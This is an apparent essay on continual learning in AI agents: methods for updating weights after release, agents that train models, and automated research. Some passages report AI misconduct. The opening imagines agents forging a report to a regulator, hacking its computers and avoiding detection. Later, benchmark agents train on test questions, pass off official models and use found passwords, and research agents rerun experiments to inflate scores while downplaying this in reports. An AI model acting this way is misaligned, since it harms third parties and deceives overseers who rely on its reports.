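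| Case | What showed an agent that a step had worked | What a failed attempt cost | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | The next picture on the screen | A few actions | None |
| Zero Energy | The response of the network | Computing time | None |
| Hugging Face | The response of the company's computers | Computing time and some risk of discovery | Little until people noticed |
| Navier–Stokes | A calculation or a check of the argument | Computing time | None |

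In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a player may take dozens of actions before completing a level, but sees the effect of each one. Many institutions provide no feedback on either individual actions or overall success, as in the example of the forged report to the electricity regulator.

In March, the ARC Prize Foundation argued that models can automate work when their training covers the subject well and the work provides an exact test of success. Models have since mastered rules in the foundation's own games that appeared nowhere in their training, which weakens the case for the first condition. The second condition has held up better, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face went wrong on the question they could not test.

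Retries also become expensive when someone is watching. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting an opponent, independently of the others. The chance that n failures all go unnoticed is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If each failure has a 1% chance of being noticed, an agent has a 37% chance of failing 100 times unnoticed. If each has a 5% chance, that falls to 0.6%. An agent trying to win over officials in a ministry might make far fewer attempts, but each would be riskier. If each failure had a 20% chance of raising suspicion, the agent would get through ten failures unnoticed about 11% of the time.

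Some work in governments and firms gives quick feedback. An agent that submits routine forms to a tax office may soon learn which ones the software rejects, and an online shop can compare two prices in an afternoon. But a new economic policy may take years to show results, and by then many other things have changed. Firms face the same difficulty when they enter a new market or merge with a rival. Agents running shops and cafés have struggled with much simpler decisions.

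Alliances are harder still, because a government may not know whether an ally would fight for it until a war begins. It can look for signs beforehand, but an obvious test of the ally's loyalty could damage the trust it was meant to measure. An AI may also get no second chance, since an ally that catches it forging messages will probably be more suspicious of the next one.

An AI that is good at fast problems could sometimes use that skill to get around slow ones. If it broke into the regulator's computers, it could read how staff reacted to the forged report instead of waiting four months for a decision. It could also learn from years of messages whom the chief engineer trusts, without contacting her. Such access could replace much learning by trial and error, but not where people settle things by phone or in person.

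An AI could also rehearse by simulating a cabinet or a board of directors and trying thousands of approaches in a day without alarming anyone. But it would be practising on its own idea of how those people behave. The agents at OpenAI had read the public version of the ExploitGym scorer, and rehearsing against that version would have confirmed their mistake.

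## Methods for updating weights after release

GPT-6 Astra did much worse at unfamiliar games when it kept only its notes. An agent that stored what it learned in its weights might lose less between sessions. Fine-tuning the model every evening on what it did that day is the obvious method, but it usually works badly. Most of the methods researchers have proposed since the start of 2025 are meant to address one of the reasons why.

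### Why daily fine-tuning fails

Suppose the building firm fine-tuned its accounts agent every evening on that day's records. The records show what the agent did, but often not whether it was right. If nobody has questioned a payment, it may be correct, or the supplier may not have noticed the error yet. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the text it trains on, so the agent would learn its mistakes along with its correct work.

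Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt, but a score contains little information. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens or weakens what it did in each attempt according to

attempt's score − average score

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts for 0.75 and each failure for −0.25. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all eight fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing. Every step in an attempt also gets the same credit, whether or not it affected the result. The method needs several attempts at the same task, but an accounts agent can't pay the same invoice eight times to compare the results.

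There may also be very little to train on. A useful correction can be a single sentence, and repeated training on such narrow material can damage a model's other abilities. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of factual questions fell by 89%. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, still reduced the score by 71%.

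A larger model would probably forget less, judging by the studies Andrew Lampinen cites. Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing old training data with the new. But the more a model has learned, the more old data it has to be retrained on, so updating it every evening would take more and more computation.

### Memories that change during reading

One approach is to confine the changes to a separate part of the model. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added a small network that acts as a memory and changes its own weights as the model reads. The model turns each token into a key k and a value v, roughly a label and the content to file under it. The memory M then tries to produce the value from the key, and its error is

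ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient of this error, ∇ℓ, shows how to change the memory's weights to reduce the error. A large gradient means that the token was surprising. The update has two parts:

Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

θ sets how strongly a new surprise changes the memory, η sets how much of the last surprise carries over, and α sets how much old content fades. The model computes all three anew for each token.

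For example, suppose a memory has one weight, currently 2, and should give 5 for a key of 1. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 5) = −6. If the step size θ and the forgetting rate α are both 0.1 and there was no earlier surprise, the surprise term S is 0.6 and the weight becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.6 = 2.4. If the next token causes no error and η, the share of S carried over, is 0.5, the weight still moves to 0.9 × 2.4 + 0.3 = 2.46. This carry-over helps the memory store what comes just after a surprise, which may matter as much as the surprise itself.

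The models had between 170 million and 760 million weights. In one test, they had to find a fact hidden in 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The best version of Titans succeeded 95% of the time, while three earlier designs that also compress text into a fixed-size memory never did.

*Titans Revisited* (2025), a later attempt to rebuild the system, found that the memory reduced the information lost when the software splits a text into chunks. But updating the memory was not enough for meaningful learning if the rest of the network stayed frozen. This suggests that a company could not simply attach such a memory to a model it had already released.

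*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to most of the network. It argues that a standard transformer learns at only two speeds. Its attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, adapt to every new token but keep nothing once the text is gone. Its feedforward layers, which store much of its knowledge, never change after training. The paper's design, Hope, replaces each feedforward layer with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Each block collects changes over a stretch of text and applies them together at the end. If a fast block overwrites something, a slower one may still hold it and can pass it back.

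Hope also changes how it learns. In Titans, training fixes the way the model makes keys and values. In Hope, small memories produce these, along with the settings for each update, and the memories themselves change during reading:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁(αI − ηkkᵀ) − η∇L(Mₜ₋₁; k, v̂)

The first term fades old content and removes some of what the memory held under the key k. The second writes the new content, using a target v̂ that the memory itself generated. The symbols differ slightly from those in Titans. Here α is the share of old content the memory keeps, η is the size of the update, L is the error and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged.

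*Are we in a continual learning overhang?* reports that the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights. Behrouz and colleagues also put the multi-speed blocks into existing Llama 3 models with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. They then gave models material on two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on ordinary in-context learning lost most of what it had gained. A model with three extra levels of memory translated almost as well as if it had studied each language separately.

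A transformer succeeded 61% of the time at retrieving the right item from a 16,000-token text containing many similar ones, while Hope without ordinary attention succeeded 15% of the time. A version that combined Hope's new blocks with attention also scored 61%. The blocks therefore look more useful as an addition to a transformer than as part of a replacement for it.

### Treating the text as training data

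Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, used a simpler rule. Their model reads about 1,000 tokens, checks how well it predicted each one, and takes a small training step:

new weights = old weights − η × average gradient of the prediction error

The model then reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights. This is ordinary pre-training continued during use, and in a small experiment it barely helped by itself. The researchers therefore also changed the original training. They let the model update itself on each training text, measured its errors as it read, and adjusted its starting weights to reduce those errors. This gave the model starting weights that were easy to improve by reading. Only the feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each is paired with a frozen layer, to protect the model's older knowledge.

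The largest model had 3 billion weights. It predicted long texts slightly better than a transformer with direct access to every earlier token, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was very bad at recalling exact details. The model has direct access to only the latest 8,000 tokens, so it can use earlier details only if they are stored in its weights. The table shows how often different models retrieved a pass key hidden in a text.

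| Length of text | Share of text still in view | With weight updates | Same view, no updates | Transformer that sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 50% | 46% | 50% | 100% |
| 32,000 tokens | 25% | 24% | 26% | 100% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12.5% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 tokens | 6.25% | 6% | 7% | 99% |

The model with weight updates succeeded about as often as the key was in view, so the updates apparently added nothing to exact recall. They had stored the general character of the text but not its details. An accounts agent that learned this way might get a better sense of what a normal invoice looks like, as the human clerk does, but it would still need a file for the suppliers' account numbers.

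These tests also measured learning within one long text, and the model returned to its starting weights before the next. This is closer to using a very long context window than to learning on the job. To make the learning last, the software would have to save the changed weights and load them the next day, and the tests don't show how a model would perform after months of this.

### Changing only the relevant slots

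Lin and colleagues tried to make lasting updates without the forgetting they had measured. They replaced one of the model's feedforward layers with a pool of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a tiny fraction. Fine-tuning every slot that a new fact used still caused forgetting, because some of those slots also helped with grammar or other general tasks. They therefore ranked the slots by

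(uses of this slot ÷ uses of all slots) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

A slot's score is its share of uses while the model reads the new material, multiplied by log((B + 1)/(b + 1)), where B is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary text and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that accounts for 2% of the new uses but appears in every batch scores 0.02 × log(1) = 0. A slot with only 0.5% of the new uses that appears in nine batches scores 0.005 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.023. Training changes the second slot but not the first.

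For the 1,000 facts, the researchers changed only the 500 highest-ranked slots at each step. The model learned the facts at least as well as with the other methods, and its score on the separate questions fell by only 11%. It also forgot much less when it learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes how to add such slots to an already trained model. This also caused little forgetting, while full fine-tuning severely damaged the model's reasoning.

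This is good evidence that choosing which weights to update can greatly reduce forgetting, though only for small models learning facts. The method does not solve the problem of the learning signal, because the researchers gave the model each fact as a plain statement and filled each training batch with paraphrases of it. An agent that misunderstood a supplier's complaint could use the same method to store a lasting misunderstanding.

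### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation gets a learning signal from the fact that a model does better with helpful material in its context window. The same model plays two roles. The teacher sees a question x and an expert's worked example c, while the student sees only the question. Training makes the student's answers more like the teacher's by reducing

KL(P(answer | x) ‖ P(answer | x, c))

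KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they match. The student generates an answer, and the teacher gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. Because the student trains on its own answers instead of copying the expert's, its behaviour has to change less.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) mainly used a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. On a software tool-use test, the model succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% when given a worked example, so the model with the example made a good teacher. The researchers then trained one model on tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn. With self-distillation, it kept each skill while learning the next, but with ordinary fine-tuning, its earlier skills quickly got worse.

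They also taught the model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. These are the percentages of questions it answered correctly:

| Method | Direct questions | Questions that required using the facts indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles themselves | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
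| No training, but the right article in view | 91% | 100% |

The first row is the closest to fine-tuning an agent on its day's paperwork, and it shows that a model may gain little from that. Self-distillation did slightly worse than giving the model the right article, but a self-distilled model no longer needs the article or software to find it.

The method worked better in larger models, probably because they learn more from the example. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and did not eliminate forgetting. The student also occasionally began an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text. The method needs expert examples, which is a more serious limit for office work, since a firm that already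 had an expert solution for every invoice would not need an agent to process them.

Hübotter and colleagues replaced the expert's example with feedback. The student attempts a task and receives a message, such as a program's error report. The teacher reevaluates the attempt given that message, and training discourages each token the teacher is now less likely to choose. This addresses the problem of giving every step the same credit. In one example, a model had to write code that returned all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The model identified the mistake in its own code without seeing a correct answer.

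On competitive programming problems, a model with 8 billion weights reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with an improved form of GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

### Writing a document into the weights

Distillation is slow. Even for a short passage, training a model to answer without the text can take between 40 seconds and several minutes. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to produce the weight change directly. This network, with 309 million weights, reads the signals that a document produces inside the main model and writes two small tables of numbers, A and B, for each layer. The layer's weights W then become

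W + αBA

where α sets the strength of the change. This is a LoRA add-on, and it is small. For a layer with 2,000 × 9,000 = 18 million weights, tables of rank 8 need only 8 × (2,000 + 9,000) = 88,000 numbers, about half a percent as many.

The researchers trained the second network on a large collection of documents until the changed model answered without a document much as the original did with it. The main tests used Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion weights. On questions about short passages, the changed model did 82.5% as well without the passage as the original did with it, and each update took less than a second. It could also recall a number hidden in a document of 40,000 tokens almost perfectly, although its context window holds only 8,000. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the changed model may answer every later question as if it were about the document, which would be a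 problem for an agent that also has other tasks.

In both self-distillation and Doc-to-LoRA, the teacher is the same model with extra text in its context, which matters for Steven Byrnes's argument about linear algebra. If the model can't understand eigenvectors from a textbook, it has no understanding of them to pass on to its weights. Repeated updates might help, because a model that had absorbed the chapter on matrices might understand the next chapter well enough to teach itself that too. The published experiments taught facts and fairly ordinary skills, so they don't show whether this would work for a chain of new concepts.

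### Whether the pieces are already at hand

In *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, Samuel Knoche argued in January 2026 that the field may be in an "overhang", meaning that the necessary pieces exist but nobody has yet combined them at scale. If so, progress could come suddenly. He wrote that models already have two superhuman memories, one in their weights and one in the context window, and lack only a path between them. He considered Titans and Hope promising versions of that path. According to Knoche, no leading model could yet update its weights during use, but Jeff Dean of Google had mentioned Titans as something the company could build into future Gemini models.

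The experiments used much smaller models than the ones companies now sell as their best.

| Method | Largest model in the experiments described here |
|---|---|
| Titans | 760 million weights |
| Hope, trained from scratch | 1.3 billion |
| Hope's blocks added to Llama 3 | 8 billion |
| End-to-end test-time training | 3 billion |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion |
| Self-distillation from examples | 14 billion |
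| Self-distillation from feedback | 8 billion |
| Doc-to-LoRA, main tests | 2 billion |

It is hard to predict from these results what would happen in a leading model. Self-distillation improved with model size, which is encouraging. But the advantage of test-time training over an ordinary transformer shrank as Tandon and colleagues used more computing power, then roughly levelled off.

The methods solve different problems, as an overhang would require. An agent could collect corrections during the day, use self-distillation at night to turn them into a learning signal, and store the results in a few memory slots. But combining the methods may be difficult. Lin and colleagues found that their sparse updates worked best with a different training algorithm than ordinary fine-tuning did, and self-distillation might need further changes.

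A reader who replied to Knoche thought that what was missing was the right data. To teach models to handle long texts, developers train them on books and PDFs, which rarely show someone failing at a task, receiving feedback and gradually improving. The reader thought Titans might already be capable of a crude form of learning on the job if developers had trained it on examples of that process. That would weaken the claim that all the necessary components already exist, but AI companies could gather the data fairly quickly, since their agents now produce enormous numbers of failures and corrections.

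### The cost of separate weights for each user

Even a method that worked well might be expensive to offer to millions of people. A company can now load one set of weights and use it to answer many customers at once. If each customer's model learns separately, the company has to store each customer's changes to the weights, and it loses much of the saving from processing requests together.

Let F be the number of weights that all users share, U the number that differ for each user, and n the number of users. If each weight takes two bytes, the memory required is

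2 × (F + nU) bytes

In one model with 760 million weights, test-time training changes 88 million of them. For 1,000 users, the totals would be:

| Weights that differ between users | Memory for 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 gigabytes |
| The 88 million that change | 177 gigabytes |
| All 760 million | 1,520 gigabytes |

But long context windows also need separate memory for each user, and a small weight change can use much less memory than the text it replaces. Charakorn and colleagues found that Gemma 2 needed more than 12 extra gigabytes to answer a question about a 128,000-token document, but less than 0.05 after Doc-to-LoRA had written the document into the weights. For 1,000 users with different documents, that would be more than 12,000 gigabytes compared with less than 50.

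Knoche is more concerned about the loss of shared processing, though he doesn't measure its effect. The problem would be worst for Hope, in which almost every weight can change. He expects that at first, either many people will share an update or a company will pay for a model trained on its own code and documents. An employer that pays a senior engineer more than $200,000 a year might find such a model worthwhile. Cursor, which makes programming software, already spreads the cost by frequently updating one model for all its users.

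The serving cost is a strong objection to giving every chatbot user a separate model, but a weak objection to small add-ons or a single model for a large firm. It would probably slow the spread of continual learning rather than prevent it. Knoche's claim is plausible for absorbing documents and facts, which several of these methods already do in small models. It is less convincing for the kind of learning Dwarkesh Patel wants, in which a worker improves by noticing what went wrong.

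### Learning from sparse feedback

None of these experiments shows a model learning from sparse feedback as well as a person does. Titans and test-time training need no feedback, but they learn only from the text they are processing. The other methods mostly start from a clear statement, a document, or an expert's example.

The method tested by Hübotter and colleagues comes closest to learning on the job. They chose programming problems so hard that the original model, given 64 attempts at one, had less than a 3% chance of solving it. They then let the model update its weights after each failure on a single problem, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would have had nothing to learn from until the first success. The model reached the same chance of finding a solution in a third as many attempts as a model that simply kept trying, or one that kept the feedback in its context window.

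A program usually fails within seconds, and the error message may show which line caused the failure. But an accounts clerk who hears in March that she annoyed a client in January has to work out which of several hundred emails and payments was to blame. She may remember that the client went quiet after a particular phone call. A model teaching itself from the same complaint would first have to use the complaint to work out what caused it. If it picked the wrong email, training would make it less likely to write similar emails, even though that one was fine.

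## AI systems that fine-tune themselves or train their successors

People chose the training material in almost all of the experiments on updating weights. If an AI system chose it instead, a frozen model could improve beyond what its notes allow in two ways. It could turn its experience into training examples and have software update its weights with them, or it could train a new model that starts with what it has learned. For example, the accounts agent might write practice questions from a year of corrected invoices, then train on them itself or use them to train its replacement.

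### Weights, chips and a way to check

Each route needs the same three things, and people control most of them.

| What it needs | To update itself | To train a successor | Who controls it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Its own, in a form it can change | A model to start from, or the means to build one | The developer, unless the model is open-weight |
| Computing power | A few chips for some hours, if the model is small | From one chip for ten hours to many thousands for months | Developers and cloud companies, though anyone can rent a little |
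| A way to check the result | Questions or tasks with known answers | The same, plus tests for whatever else might have changed | Mostly the people who write the tests |

An agent that runs on Claude or GPT-6 Astra can't change its own weights, because it reaches them only through servers that the developer controls. But anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and so can an agent with a suitable computer.

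Small training runs are cheap. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for an H100, a specialised AI chip, at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so ten hours of training on one chip costs at most $30. OpenRSI, a research community that builds tests of AI-run model development, lists a more realistic post-training task that takes 20,864 chip-hours, or $52,000 to $63,000 at the same prices. Pre-training a leading model costs far more, and very few organisations could pay for it.

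A developer can give an agent everything it needs to train another model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly vague prompt. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that this saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks and notes that the 81-page system card leaves it out. So the second route is already in commercial use, at least in part. But Luna is the fastest and cheapest model in its family, not the most capable, so Sol did not produce a model better than itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the whole family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

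### SEAL

The best-known experiment on the first route is SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on a text as it stands, whereas SEAL has the model rewrite the text first. They compare this to a student who rewrites a lecture in her own notes before an exam because it helps her learn the material.

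The model first reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which in the main experiment is a list of statements that follow from the passage. Software then fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list:

θ′ = fine-tune(θ, self-edit)

The copy, with its new weights θ′, answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score determines the reward. In the simplest version, a self-edit earns 1 if the copy outscores the original model and 0 otherwise. For each passage, the researchers instead rewarded only the best of five self-edits, then trained the original model to write more like the winners.

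If the accounts agent worked this way, it might read a supplier's letter offering 2% off any invoice paid within ten days. One of its statements could be that a £1,000 invoice costs £980 if the firm pays on day nine. Training on that statement, which isn't in the letter, might better prepare a model for the question the clerk will ask.

The experiment used a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the researchers tested every self-edit on three copies. That makes 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 fine-tuning runs a round, which took about six hours on two H100s. These are the percentages of questions the model then answered correctly about new passages:

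| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own statements, before SEAL's rounds | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own statements, after SEAL's rounds | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After two rounds, the small model's own statements helped it slightly more than those written by the much larger GPT-4.1, and further rounds added little. Learning to write better self-edits added 7.3 points for single passages but only 2.8 points for 200 passages together, where most of the gain came from simply having the model restate the text. The researchers had picked passages that the model understood easily when it could see them, so an agent that stored the passages and reread them would probably have scored well above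 47%.

In a second experiment, a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights chose settings for its own training on grid puzzles, which it had to solve from a few examples. It decided whether to make extra examples by rotating, flipping or resizing the originals, how fast to learn, and how many times to repeat the material. After practice on 11 puzzles, its choices led to the right answer in 72.5% of 40 attempts on eight other puzzles, up from 20% before the practice. With the examples only in its context window, the model solved none of the eight. Settings chosen by people solved all eight, but the researchers had selected puzzles for which such settings worked.

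### What SEAL forgets

Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model a series of passages and updated its weights after each one. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as the edits accumulated, though it never collapsed completely. SEAL does nothing to prevent this because the reward depends only on the new passage, so a self-edit that damages older knowledge is rewarded as much as one that preserves it. The researchers suggest penalising self-edits that make the model worse at earlier tasks, but someone would have to keep testing those tasks, and the number of tasks would grow with every edit.

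SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage it practises on, and checking a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in view. This might work for simple facts, but if the accounts agent misread the supplier's letter, it would probably base its questions on the same misreading and then reward itself for wrong answers.

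In SEAL, a person still wrote the instruction telling the model what kind of training material to produce. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a model with 8 billion weights also write this instruction and choose some of the training settings. When the model kept no record of its earlier instructions, it did about as well as it did with SEAL's original instruction. When it could see its best and worst attempts, it peaked at 45.1%. The best human-written instruction, which simply asked for the passage to be rewritten in a few ways, reached 50.3%.

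The model's instructions also soon became very similar. The record of past attempts helped at first but could speed this up, because the model kept returning to what had worked. A larger model might explore more widely, but on this evidence a model can learn to fill in a training plan more easily than it can devise one.

### Agents that train small models

PostTrainBench, released by Rank and colleagues in March 2026, tests the second route on a small scale. An agent receives a model that has only been pre-trained, one H100 GPU for ten hours and internet access, and must raise the model's score on a given benchmark. It gets no training data or starter code. The test uses four models with 1.7 billion to 4 billion weights and seven benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice.

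In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma 3 to write short programs. It found a dataset online, filtered out the test problems and started training on 203,178 examples. The training timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file, and trained twice more. Gemma's score went from zero to 37.3%, and running the agent itself cost $4.62.

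The overall score is a weighted average, in which the untrained models get 7.5% and the official versions from their developers 51.1%. The last column below shows how much of that gap each agent closed:

(agent − untrained) / (official − untrained)

The later scores come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which presents a harness designed for this kind of work.

| Agent | Score | Share of the gap closed |
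|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0% | 72% |

This is fast progress, since Sonnet 4.5 came out only in September 2025. But the comparison favors the agents, because developers train a model to be good at many things, while an agent in PostTrainBench trains it for one benchmark and can let everything else get worse. That is how an agent raised Gemma to 89% on a test of using software tools, when Google's own version scored 67%. Also, showing the untrained models a few examples in their context windows brought them to 18.1%, more than Opus 4.5 achieved by training them.

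Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting the official model as their own work, or using passwords they had found to generate data with another company's model. Rank and colleagues had a second AI model look for broken rules and gave any run it flagged the untrained model's score. An agent improving its own successor would need a similar check, or it might produce a model that is good only at the test.

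*TrainExplorer* reports that ordinary agents stick to the first training strategy they think of and change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. Its harness gives the agent a library of more than 300 papers and makes it change one component at a time. GLM-5.2 then switched strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code, and scored 7.3 points higher with the same weights. Again, people had noticed what the agents did wrong and built the remedy into the software. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead generates practice tasks to train the skill into the model.

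### Reinventing a human method

An agent can do well on PostTrainBench by applying known techniques, but a system that lacks continual learning might have to invent a new one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to find a new post-training method as good as a recently published one they had never seen. The published method was Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation from feedback, so the agents were trying to rediscover one of the more promising ideas for continual learning.

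GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. Epoch lowered the figure to 15% to account for the slowdown, and Sol seemed to have copied older methods from memory. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models exaggerated what they had done. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If a method has no effect and chance moves its score by a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will still look about 1.5 points better than the average run. The agents' records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing.

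Newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data, and they did better than older models but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of it from memory and did not mention where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to build it, got several bad results and gave up. Fable 5 fell short even when given the original paper. Carrying out an idea is therefore part of the difficulty, along with having one.

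Epoch tested only one invention, and a leading company could use far more than 3,000 chip-hours. Agents have also done better when the goal was a single number they could keep improving. Prime Intellect had agents reduce the number of training steps, initially 3,290, that a tiny language model needs to reach a fixed prediction error. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents beat the human baseline on this task, mostly by trying many small changes.

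### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could handle research that has no such number. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers, one about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on model usage and further credits for chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

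They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, concluded that the ideas were wrong, and presented the weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

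The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of doing better experiments. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question, but the scores were low enough that these biases probably didn't decide the outcome. The AI seems to have lacked judgment that people learn over years of research, such as knowing when a result is good enough and when to abandon an idea.

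### Whether research agents get better with practice

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* tests whether agents with frozen weights learn any of this from one task to the next. Five agents worked through short sequences of machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes per problem. The problems in a sequence shared a feature, such as their underlying data or type of seasonal pattern. Each agent did every sequence twice, once keeping its files and history between problems and once starting each problem without them.

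The main measure is the agent's best score so far, averaged over the time allowed. If B is the time limit, this is

(1 / B) × ∫ best score at time t dt

Suppose two agents both finish with 0.8, but one gets there after 5 minutes and the other after 15. The first averages 0.8 × 25/30 = 0.67 and the second 0.8 × 15/30 = 0.40. The table shows how many points, out of 100, each agent gained by keeping its experience.

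| Agent | Best score averaged over time | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents worked faster with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better results. Agents with experience led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through a task, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. The benefit came mostly from producing a first working solution sooner. After that first solution, every agent improved slightly less with its experience than without it.

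The researchers also gave agents written lessons, either from earlier tasks or from an unrelated sequence. The relevant lessons gave three of the four agents a better first solution but made their search less efficient overall, and did little to improve final scores. Very specific lessons led Sonnet 4.6 to keep using a weaker type of model. Cheong and colleagues similarly found that a record of past successes narrowed the search for training instructions.

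These sequences had only three to five tasks, so they can't show what a year of research would do. But they give little reason to expect that notes alone will turn today's agents into experienced researchers.

### How long the missing ability would delay AI

Some people expect automated researchers to develop continual learning soon, as they do in *AI 2027*. If that happens, even an AI that needs continual learning to gain power would be held back only briefly.

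The argument is strongest if continual learning needs only steady engineering. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's view in June 2026 was that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, with people making only a few percent of the decisions about direction. If existing methods for updating weights only need to be combined, tuned and scaled, agents could do much of that work, because they are good at engineering and benchmarks of learning from experience would give them a score to improve. If continual learning needs a new kind of network, the failures in the tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues matter much more.

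If good research depends on judgement that people acquire through years of practice, agents may need continual learning before they can invent it. That need would not block progress, because people can supply the judgement while agents do the rest of the work. In a small pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning program with the help of an AI model. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as users of the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

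But faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* mentions limited computing power and the need for data from the real world as obstacles that could remain after agents become good researchers. Let T be the time people would need without AI, w the share of it that AI cannot shorten, and s the speed-up on the rest. The time required is then

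T × (w + (1 − w) / s)

If people would need ten years to develop continual learning, and AI speeds up everything except unavoidable waiting tenfold, the time needed depends mostly on w, the share of those ten years spent waiting. Continual learning would arrive in 1.9 years if w is a tenth and in 5.5 years if w is half. These numbers are only illustrations.

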